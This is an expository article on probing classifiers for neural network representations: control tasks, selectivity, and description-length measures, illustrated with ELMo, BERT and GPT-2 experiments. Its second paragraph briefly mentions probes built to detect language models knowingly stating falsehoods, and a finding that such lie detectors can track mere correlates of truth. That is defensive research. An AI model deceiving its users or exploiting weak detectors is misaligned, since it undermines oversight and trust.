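# Information-theoretic probing and the dispute over what probe accuracy measures

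## What a probe is and why its accuracy is ambiguous

A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations inside a neural network and predicts some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, its grammatical role, or the tense of the sentence. People can't interpret these activations by reading them, so a classifier that recovers a familiar property from them seems to show that the network has learned something about that property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. By 2018 researchers had applied it to sentence encoders, translation systems and computer vision.

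A probe is itself trained on thousands of labelled examples, so high accuracy may reflect what the network computed or what the probe learned from the labels. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups proposed rival measures to replace or correct accuracy. The same doubt applies to newer uses of the method. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts to detect when language models knowingly state falsehoods. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many earlier probes of this kind track things merely correlated with truth, such as compliance with instructions.

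### Representations and the networks that produce them

A language network turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and each successive layer computes a new vector for that word. The vector at a given layer is the word's representation there. The word "blind" is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love", two sentences from *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020). These are two word tokens, or occurrences, of a single word type, or vocabulary item. A contextual representation, which the network computes from the whole sentence, can distinguish the two tokens, whereas a vector that depends only on the word type cannot.

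Most of the experiments in the dispute used two contextual models from 2018, both tiny by 2026 standards. ELMo (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018, *Deep contextualized word representations*) learned from about 30 million sentences to predict each word from the words before it and, separately, from the words after it. It produces three vectors per token. Layer 0 depends only on the word's spelling, and layers 1 and 2 come from recurrent layers (LSTMs) that run over the sentence in both directions. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*) learned to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides. It has either 12 layers with vectors of 768 numbers or 24 layers with vectors of 1,024.

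Researchers compare these models with cruder representations. FastText gives every word type one fixed vector, learned from large amounts of text and from the character sequences inside words. A one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary and has a single 1 at the word's position, so it encodes only the word's identity. A network with random weights has the same architecture as a trained one but has not learned from text.

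### Linear and multi-layer probes

To probe a network, a researcher runs labelled text through it, collects the vectors at one layer and trains a classifier, called the probe, on them. The network's weights do not change while the probe learns, so the probe's accuracy must come from the vectors, from its own training, or from both.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give the usual forms. For a word with representation *h*, a linear probe computes

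softmax(*Ah* + *b*).

The matrix *A* and the vector *b* produce one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, puts a hidden layer in between:

softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*)),

where *g* replaces negative numbers with zero. (The formula leaves out constant terms.) The hidden layer allows the probe to respond to combinations of features that no weighted sum could pick out. It also makes the probe much bigger. Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task has 45 tags, and an ELMo vector has 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe needs about 46,000 weights. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units needs more than a million.

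Researchers disagreed about whether to use linear or more complex probes well before anyone applied information theory to probing. The argument for linear probes is that they find information that is easily accessible. The argument against them is that training doesn't push most language networks to store grammatical categories in a form that a linear classifier can separate, so a linear probe may miss a property that is there. Some researchers added that the choice hardly mattered, because simple and complex probes tended to rank representations in the same order. Belinkov notes that the order can flip when representations are ranked by a measure other than accuracy.

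Part-of-speech tagging is the most common task in the dispute. Two others concern dependencies, the links in a grammatical tree that attach each word to the word it depends on, called its head. In both example sentences "love" attaches to "blind", under the usual convention that "is" is not the head of its clause. But "love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the direct object in "greed can blind love". In dependency labelling, the probe receives the representations of the two linked words and predicts the relation between them. In dependency edge prediction, it predicts which position in the sentence holds a word's head, so the number of possible answers grows with the sentence's length.

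### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Accuracy measures only how often the probe's top guess is right. Several proposed replacements also depend on the probabilities the probe assigns to the possible answers, and they use three quantities from information theory.

Entropy is the uncertainty about a label before anyone looks at the representation. For a label *T* whose values *t* have probabilities *p*(*t*), it is

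*H*(*T*) = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*).

Two equally likely labels give an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy *H*(*T* | *R*) is the average uncertainty left once the representation *R* is known, and mutual information is the difference:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*).

This definition uses the true probability of every label given every representation, so it doesn't depend on any probe. A probe only estimates these probabilities, as *q*(*t* | *r*), and its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ *q*(*t* | *r*) over the correct labels. Cross-entropy can equal the conditional entropy but never fall below it.

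Suppose that half the words in a toy language are nouns and half are verbs, and that a representation takes one of two values, equally often. With one value, the word is a noun 90 per cent of the time; with the other, it is a verb 90 per cent of the time. The entropy of the label is 1 bit. Its conditional entropy given the representation is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. Suppose also that a probe always assigns the likelier label a probability of 70 per cent instead of 90. Its cross-entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.7 − 0.1 log₂ 0.3, or about 0.64 bits, which gives an estimate of 0.36 bits for the mutual information. The estimate is 0.17 bits too low because the probe's probabilities are wrong. The probe's accuracy is still 90 per cent, the same as that of a probe that assigns the correct probabilities.

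### Why a strong probe can learn almost anything

A layer could represent each word by copying the whole sentence as one-hot vectors, with a marker for the word's position. Such a layer would have done no grammatical analysis. Yet a large enough probe, with enough labelled examples, could learn to tag and parse from its vectors, since ordinary taggers and parsers also work from the sentence alone. Hewitt and Liang make the general point that if a representation loses no information about its input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. High accuracy would then mainly reflect what the probe can learn rather than what the network has worked out. This concern extends to real networks, since Pimentel and colleagues later proved, under a mild assumption, that BERT's vectors hold as much information about a word's label as the sentence itself.

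An experiment had already pointed to the problem. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) tested which kind of training gives a network the most grammatical information. They trained LSTM networks on translation, language modelling, predicting the neighbouring sentence, or reproducing the input, using between 1 million and 63 million sentences. For comparison, they left some networks at their random starting weights. Their probe, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, predicted parts of speech and "supertags", a set of 1,327 finer labels that record how a word can combine with its neighbours. They also compared the results with a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

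The table shows accuracy in per cent. The trained column gives the best result for any trained network, which was always a bidirectional language model. The untrained column gives the result for the first LSTM layer of a network with random weights.

| Task | Share of probe training data | Best trained network | Untrained network | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 97.0 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
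| Part of speech | 10% | 96.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 93.1 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62.3 |

Zhang and Bowman trained probes to predict parts of speech. With all the training data, the probe on an untrained network scored within about three points of the probe on the best trained network, and higher than the probe on any network trained to reproduce its input. When they cut the probe training data to 1 per cent, roughly 400 sentences, the gap between the untrained network and the best trained one widened to 20 points, and the untrained network scored below the lookup table.

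Zhang and Bowman's explanation was memorisation. A random network still mixes information about neighbouring words into each vector, and a probe with plenty of examples can learn which configurations of words go with which tags. To check this, they trained probes to identify the word a fixed number of places away from a given word, choosing from about 1,000 moderately frequent words. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any of the trained ones. This evidence is indirect, because it shows that the neighbours' identities were available but not that the tagging probe used them. It does fit the collapse at 1 per cent well. It also suggests that training made the networks worse at preserving the exact input words but made grammatical categories easier to learn from few examples.

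The result is awkward because the networks were the same in every row. Only the amount of probe training data changed, yet the apparent advantage of training the networks ranged from 3 points to 20. The experiment doesn't show which amount of data is right. It is also hard to tell whether a given score is high. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. On Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech task with full data, it would be lower than the score of the lookup table, which ignores context.

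### Three meanings of "encodes"

When a probe succeeds, researchers often say that the network "encodes" the property. Belinkov found that early papers took good accuracy as a sign of the "quality" of a representation, or of the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without defining these terms. Some went further and took a linear probe's success as a sign that the network relied on the property. These interpretations mix at least three separate claims.

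A property is *present* if someone could recover it from the representation by any method. Every grammatical property is present in the copied sentence above, so presence is a weak claim. A property is *easy to extract* if a limited probe can recover it. The limit might be on the probe's form, its size or the number of its training examples. Ease of extraction can distinguish a trained network from a random one, but it always depends on the limit, as the table shows. A property is *used* if the network's output depends on it. Probe accuracy doesn't measure this dependence, so a researcher has to change the representation and see what happens to the output.

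A property that is easy to extract from a representation, or that the network uses, must be present in it, but ease of extraction and use do not imply each other. A network may use a property in a form that a linear probe cannot extract, since the network's own later layers are not linear, and a property that any probe could find may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The confusion has lasted long enough that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still need to list the claim that a model uses a property among the inappropriate conclusions from probing. They also warn against inferring from low accuracy that a property is absent, because the probe may be too weak. And they distinguish between a property that is merely computable from a representation and one that is encoded in it "in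 any meaningful sense", which is close to the distinction at issue in the earlier dispute.

That dispute largely began in 2019, when Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which test how well a probe can learn random labels. In March 2020, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) suggested counting the bits needed to transmit the labels, a number that rises if the probe is complex or needs a lot of data. A month later, Pimentel, Valvoda and their co-authors took nearly the opposite position: if the goal is to estimate mutual information, the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex. Some of them soon modified that view in *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), which argued for reporting accuracy and complexity together. Other groups tested whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activations and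 checking whether the network's predictions got worse.

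## Random labels as a test of the probe: Hewitt and Liang, 2019

Most English words almost always take the same part-of-speech tag. A probe that can identify a word from its vector can therefore do well by memorising each word's usual tag, even if the network has not sorted words into parts of speech. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's 2019 blog post about the work, illustrates this problem with an invented language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S. The network's representation has only two symbols and doesn't separate R from S. But if the representation also reveals the word's identity, a probe can memorise which words are R and which are S.

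Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained the same kind of probe on the same representations a second time, with labels it could learn only by memorising.

### How a control task works

A control task keeps the inputs and the label set of the real task but replaces the labels. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew one of the 45 tags at random for each word type, independently of all other types. They then gave that tag to every token of the type, whatever its context. They drew from the distribution of tags in the corpus, so common tags stayed common. If *C*(*v*) is the tag drawn for word type *v*, the correct answers for a sentence *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ are

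*C*(*x*₁), …, *C*(*x*ₙ).

The network cannot have learned the random labels, because they have nothing to do with language. A probe can still learn them by identifying each word and memorising its label.

The sentences "love is blind" and "greed can blind love" contain five word types. The last two columns of this table show one possible random draw for each.

| Word type | Real tag in "love is blind" | Real tag in "greed can blind love" | Control tag | Control attachment |
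|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | noun | noun | adjective | last word |
| is | verb | – | noun | itself |
| blind | adjective | verb | noun | first word |
| greed | – | noun | modal | itself |
| can | – | modal | verb | last word |

Under this draw, the correct control tags for "love is blind" are adjective, noun, noun, and those for "greed can blind love" are modal, verb, noun, adjective. "Blind" is tagged as a noun both times, although it is really an adjective in the first sentence and a verb in the second. A probe that memorises one label for each of the five words gets all seven control tags right. It can get at most six of the seven real tags right, because it gives "blind" the same tag in both sentences.

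Dependency edge prediction needs a different kind of random label because its answers are positions, and a fixed position such as "seventh" doesn't exist in a four-word sentence. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave each word type one of three rules, with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. In the example, "love" attaches to position 3 in the first sentence and to position 4 in the second, where it is the last word. The links may not form a tree, but this doesn't affect the evaluation, which scores each word separately.

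Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high selectivity does well on the real labels but is much worse at memorising arbitrary ones. Control accuracy has a ceiling slightly below 100 per cent, because a probe can only guess the labels of words that did not appear in its training data.

The test depends on giving every token of a word the same label. If a researcher shuffles the labels freely, nothing learned in training carries over to the test data, and even a probe that can memorise a great deal will score at chance. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models scored between 0.69 and 0.91 on a three-way classification task with the real labels, and 0.332 on average with shuffled ones. This shows that the real labels follow a pattern that the probes can find in the vectors, but not whether the probes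 relied on a shortcut, such as memorised words, to find it.

### How much the probes memorised

Hewitt and Liang ran their main study on ELMo's layer 1, using about 40,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of hand-annotated English. For tags, they compared a linear probe with MLPs that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one. To find the head of word *i*, this probe gives every position *j* in the sentence the score

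*h*ⱼᵀ*Ah*ᵢ,

plus a constant, and then applies a softmax over the positions.

The table shows accuracies in per cent. The first three columns of figures are for the default probes. The last two give selectivity with dropout and with settings that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand after looking at selectivity.

| Task | Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | With dropout | With chosen settings |
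|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Tags | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Tags | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| Edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

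In part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, but it raised accuracy on the random labels from 71.2 to 92.8 per cent. The linear probe had already memorised many of the random labels, and the MLP learned them, for thousands of words, almost as well as it learned the real tags. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the MLP's slightly higher tagging accuracy might come from the probe's extra capacity rather than from anything in ELMo.

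Dropout, which sets a random share of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. In this study it made the tagging MLPs slightly less selective. One likely reason is that researchers use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. A probe that memorises word types has little gap to narrow, because each word keeps its control label in the test sentences.

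Dropout made the simpler probes more selective, and it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7. Those figures are from Hewitt and Liang's table, but their text gives 16.7 as the selectivity of the default bilinear probe, which has no dropout. By the table, the default bilinear probe beat the one-layer MLP by about 7 points of selectivity, not 17. The bilinear settings they finally chose were slightly more accurate than plain dropout but less selective.

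Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better for tags. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the one-layer MLP still scored 97.2 on the real tags, but its control accuracy fell from 92.8 to 80.6. Ten units were evidently enough to separate the parts of speech but not to store arbitrary labels for a whole vocabulary. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on tags, but on edges it greatly reduced real accuracy. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked better for edges. It raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. None of these methods worked across a broad range of settings, so finding a selective MLP took a search. Voita and Titov later tried to avoid that search by measuring description length on the same control tasks.

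Hewitt and Liang accepted that a researcher might prefer an MLP to the more selective bilinear probe for finding syntactic edges. Even with the chosen settings, the two-layer MLP found 92.8 per cent of edges and the bilinear probe 91.0. They took this difference as a sign that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of selective and unselective probes by training ten linear probes and ten one-layer MLPs on part-of-speech tags and reading through the errors. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where the linear probes tended to label the adjective as a noun. The linear probes were better at recognising singular proper nouns (NNP), which the MLPs often labelled as plural (NNPS) when they ended in -s, as in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and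 Liang suggested that the MLPs were combining separate signals for plurals and proper names into a category that ELMo itself had not formed. They did not test this explanation, and they reported the trend without counts.

### The comparison of ELMo's layers

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's layer 1 than from layer 2, which suggested that layer 1 represents them better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added a baseline that ran an untrained LSTM over ELMo's spelling-based layer 0. Subtracting their figures gives the control accuracies below.

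| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: control | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The linear probe's accuracy is 0.6 points higher on layer 1 than on layer 2, but its selectivity is 5.4 points higher on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that because layer 1 is closer to the input, a probe can more easily identify the word and use it as a clue to the tag. Layer 1's small lead in accuracy might then reflect easier access to the word's identity rather than a better representation of its part of speech.

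The same reasoning changes how to interpret the comparison with the untrained network. The MLP scored 97.1 on the untrained LSTM and 97.0 on layer 2, so accuracy alone showed no benefit from training. But probes on layer 2 were much worse at identifying words, so Hewitt and Liang argued that these probes' accuracy must depend more on something the network had learned.

The columns also show that layer 2 is more selective only because its control accuracy is 6.0 points lower than layer 1's. Its real accuracy is lower too. So the comparison shows that word identity is harder to extract from layer 2, but not that part of speech is easier to extract. Hewitt similarly concedes in a blog post that the result "merely reopens the question". Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2 as more selective with every probe on both tasks, but their own table gives the bilinear edge probe a selectivity of 6.7 on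 layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. Later work on conditional probing measured more directly what a layer adds once the probe already has the word's identity.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues agreed in 2020 that probing needs baselines but objected to this one. They proposed control functions instead, which remove information from the representation and leave the labels alone. (Other researchers later argued that the two approaches are equivalent.)

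They complained that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same label. For English tags this is a modest distortion. Zhang and Bowman's lookup table, which ignores context, got about 90 per cent of tags right, so context decides only a small share of cases.

The objection is more serious for properties that depend heavily on the sentence. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for 12 properties on two Pythia language models, at 19 points in each model's training, and used control tasks much like Hewitt and Liang's. Selectivity stayed negative in both models for the distance between a word and its head and for the word's depth in the grammatical tree. Both properties vary from sentence to sentence, while a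 word's control label is fixed, so memorising words solves the control task but not the real one. Negative selectivity here may mean only that the real task is harder, so it is poor evidence that the network lacks the property. For the same reason, it makes little sense to compare the selectivity of tags with that of edges.

Pimentel and colleagues also pointed out that a lookup table with no learned parameters is the best possible "probe" for a control task. It returns the label that each word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Its accuracy is

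1 − (share of new words) × (1 − share of the most common label).

If 5 per cent of test tokens were new words and the most common label covered 15 per cent of tokens, the lookup table would score 1 − 0.05 × 0.85, or about 95.8 per cent. This calculation is correct but does little to weaken Hewitt and Liang's argument, because they had designed the task so that only memorisation could solve it and had described nearly the same ceiling themselves. The table also receives the word itself, while a probe must first identify the word from a vector.

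Another objection is that memorisation is part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it. Nobody can deduce from a rule that "greed" is a noun, for example. One answer is that it matters whether the network or the probe did the memorising. If the network has already stored the fact that "greed" is a noun in an easily readable form, a small probe can find it without storing anything about "greed".

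However, selectivity does not fully capture this difference. Suppose a network stores each word's usual tag in one part of its vector and the word's identity in another, and both are equally easy to read. A probe could read the tag directly, but it could also use the word's identity to learn the control labels. Selectivity would then be low even though the network had already done all the memorising that the real task needed. The objection therefore has some force against using selectivity to rank representations, but less against using it to warn that a probe could have scored well by memorising.

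Finally, Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusions from Hewitt and Liang's two examples of misleading probes. They argue that although the MLPs confused NNP with NNPS, they made fewer errors overall than the linear probes. And if layer 2 outperforms an untrained baseline with a linear probe but not with an MLP, that shows only that the information is easier to extract from layer 2, not that the baseline lacks it.

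Pimentel and colleagues are right about the baseline, but Hewitt and Liang could accept the point because they were closer to asking whether the information is easy to extract than whether it is present, which was Pimentel and colleagues' question. The argument about proper nouns is weaker. The MLPs led by only 0.1 points overall, and a higher total score doesn't show that a particular distinction came from the network rather than the probe. If Hewitt and Liang's guess about the -s endings is right, the MLPs learned a category of their own. Neither side ran an experiment that could settle this.

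### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. That description doesn't fit the probe in *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022), which has no separate classifier. Li, Cotterell and Sachan put a sequence of 200 vectors, called a prefix, in front of the input to GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, and had the model produce the part-of-speech label. They trained only the prefix.

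They compared this prompt-based probe with an MLP and a linear probe, using both the pretrained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained GPT-2 | MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
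| Trained GPT-2 | Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random GPT-2 | Prompt | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random GPT-2 | MLP | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random GPT-2 | Linear | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

The two usual checks led to opposite conclusions about the prompt. It scored 74.48 per cent on control tags, which made it the least selective of the three probes. But on the random network it scored only slightly above the 12.58 per cent that comes from always guessing the most common tag, so by that check it learned the least by itself.

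Li and colleagues explained the conflict by questioning the assumption that control accuracy reflects only the probe. If it did, it should be about the same on any representation, but for all three probes it was much lower on the random network than on the trained one. A trained network evidently makes words easier to recognise, which helps a probe memorise arbitrary labels for them.

Hewitt and Liang's own results support this. Their linear probe had a control accuracy of 75.7, 71.2 or 65.2, depending on the representation, and they relied on that variation in their argument about ELMo's layers. In their experiments, though, the untrained LSTM made memorising easier rather than harder. That LSTM ran over ELMo's own word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues had reset every weight in GPT-2.

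The prompt-based probe isn't necessarily the better instrument. Li and colleagues suggested that noise in a random network may prevent a prefix from learning. If so, a low score on a random network is weak evidence of what the prefix learns on a trained network. With a prompt, the network also acts as the classifier, so its own capacity to associate words with labels contributes to the control score. Selectivity is easiest to interpret when a researcher compares separate classifiers on the same vectors.

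### Adapting control tasks to other shortcuts

Researchers still use control tasks, often outside the setting for which Hewitt and Liang designed them. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a part-of-speech control task for six languages and probed seven models. Selectivity was positive in every layer for every language except Igbo, which the models' training data covered poorly. They could not use the method for classifying news articles by topic, because it assigns random labels to individual words rather than whole articles. Identifying names of people and places was also a problem, because names can span several words. For those tasks, they compared the models with untrained networks.

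Some experiments can rule out word memorisation by design. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probed language models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word, and no word in the test set had appeared in the probe's training data. The paper argues that control tasks are unnecessary in this case, since memorising the training words would not help the probe on the test set. Letter counts can be tested this way because there are plenty of words to divide up, but it would be hard to do the same for determiners such as "the" and "a" because English has few of them.

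Random labels still expose false successes in more recent work. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports MLP probes that seemed to recover an object's colour from the activations of six models. The right answer was among a probe's ten best guesses at least 82 per cent of the time. But probes trained on control labels did as well or better on every model, scoring 88.2 per cent on one where the original probe scored 82.4, and the paper rejected all six results. The task had only about eight colours, so ten guesses would almost always include the right one.

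In other settings, the likely shortcut is something other than a word or a common label, and the control has to match it. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to compare two sets of questions and detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The sets may differ in wording or style, so the method requires both a random-label control and the strongest classifier a researcher can build from those surface differences.

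In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted control tasks to position in a text. They took a language model's activations at each step of its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer, and inserted them into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. They trained linear probes to predict this label on 25 reasoning tasks in two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

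Activations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do fairly well by working out the position and learning how often that position succeeds. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to check for this:

- The **origin control** gives every position in the chain one fixed random label. It carries Hewitt and Liang's design over from word types to positions.
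- The **within-position control** shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer show which questions succeeded.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering example above a random failed one, so chance is 0.5. The table gives averages over the 25 tasks.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control | Selectivity, origin | Selectivity, within-position |
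|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

The origin control measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels for positions, while the within-position control measures how much position helps to predict the real labels. Position helps very little. A control in Hewitt and Liang's original style can therefore overstate how much a shortcut contributes to the real score, because a probe may be able to memorise far more than is useful for the real task.

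Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, so position alone does not explain their success. In one case, Qwen on a task about judging causes, it was only 0.042. That probe's AUROC was only 0.524, and its selectivity against the origin control was slightly negative.

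## Counting the bits needed to send the labels: Voita and Titov, 2020

Before 2020, researchers could use probe accuracy to distinguish real tags from random ones, or trained networks from untrained ones, only by restricting the probe. Hewitt and Liang shrank its hidden layer, and Zhang and Bowman cut its training data to 1 per cent. Voita and Titov argued that both methods indirectly measured the effort needed to predict a property well. If a representation has a clear structure, a small probe or a few examples will be enough. They proposed measuring this effort in bits and adding the number of bits needed to correct the probe's remaining errors.

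Their measure comes from the minimum description length principle, which Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, trace to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen. According to this principle, the best model *M* of some data *D* is the one with the smallest total

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*),

where *L*(*M*) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and *L*(*D* | *M*) is the number needed to describe the data to someone who has the model. A more complex model usually fits the data better, but it takes more bits to describe.

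### Why cross-entropy is a codelength

Suppose Alice has a set of representations and their labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The number of bits she needs is the codelength, and a short codelength means the representations contain a lot of information about the labels in a form that is easy to learn. The researcher calculates this length without sending a message. Voita and Titov took this set-up from Blier and Ollivier (2018), who used it for image classifiers in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*.

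If four tags have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, Alice can send them as 0, 10, 110 and 111. None of these codewords is the beginning of another, so Bob always knows where one ends. The codewords are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long, and each length equals −log₂ of the tag's probability. Alice sends an average of 1.75 bits per tag, which is the entropy of the tags.

The same relation holds for any code of this kind. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, derive it from Kraft's inequality, which says that the codeword lengths ℓ(*t*) must satisfy

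Σ 2^(−ℓ(*t*)) ≤ 1.

Alice therefore can't keep shortening one codeword without eventually lengthening others, just as she can't raise the probability of one tag without lowering that of others. Conversely, any probabilities *q*(*t*) give a code whose lengths are within one bit of −log₂ *q*(*t*). Choosing a code is in effect choosing a probability distribution, and a probe supplies a distribution over the tags for every representation.

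For a whole sequence of labels *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ with representations *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, the probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add up:

*L* = −Σ log₂ *q*(*t*ᵢ | *r*ᵢ).

Rounding adds at most one bit to the whole message. Before rounding, the message's length is the cross-entropy loss that researchers already minimise when they train a probe, summed over all the labels, so training a probe is the same as looking for a short code.

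However, this formula assumes that Bob already has the probe. A very large probe could memorise every label and bring the sum close to zero, but Bob could not decode the message without the probe. Alice also has to get the probe to Bob, and the methods below differ in how she does it.

### The uniform, variational and online codes

The simplest method uses no probe. Alice treats all *K* labels as equally likely, so *n* labels cost

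*n* log₂ *K*

bits. Voita and Titov use this uniform code as a baseline. They define compression as the uniform codelength divided by the codelength with a probe, so higher compression is better.

Alice could also send every weight of a trained probe and then the labels, but this is wasteful. The default tagging probe in Voita and Titov's experiments has about 2.07 million weights. At 32 bits each, the weights would take 66 million bits, nearly 13 times as many as the uniform code needs for all the tags.

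The **variational code** saves bits by sending each weight only as precisely as necessary. Before seeing the labels, Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the probe's weights θ. Alice then finds a second distribution, β, which describes the weights that suit the labels and how precisely each has to be set. The codelength is

KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [ Σ log₂ *q*_θ(*t*ᵢ | *r*ᵢ) ].

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far β is from the prior and gives the number of bits needed to send the probe. The second is the average number of bits needed to send the labels when the probe's weights are drawn from β. Alice chooses β to minimize the total.

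Suppose a single weight has a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If β is the same as the prior, the weight adds nothing to the code length, because the labels have not determined it at all. If β has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight adds 3.3 bits. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits. The bits-back argument formally justifies this count. Alice uses a random string to draw the weights from β, and Bob can recover this string once he has the labels. She can therefore use it to carry another message, whose length is subtracted from the total.

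Voita and Titov used a more elaborate prior, taken from a method for compressing neural networks, that favors removing whole units from the probe during training. This gives two measures of the probe's complexity, the KL term and the number of units that remain.

The **online code** never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels with the uniform code. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next one. After each block they retrain on everything sent so far. If the blocks end at *n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₛ = *n*, the codelength is

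*n*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ *q*_θᵢ(*t*ⱼ | *r*ⱼ),

where θᵢ are the weights after training on the first *n*ᵢ labels, and *j* runs over the labels in the next block. Voita and Titov sent 0.1 per cent of the labels in the first block and roughly doubled the total with each block after that: to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 per cent, then to 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50 and finally 100. A probe trained on half the labels therefore encodes the other half.

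Voita and Titov also estimated how much of the online codelength is due to the probe itself. They trained the probe on all the labels and subtracted its total cross-entropy on them from the online codelength. The cross-entropy is the number of bits needed to send the labels if Bob already has the final probe, so the difference is the number of extra bits needed because he doesn't.

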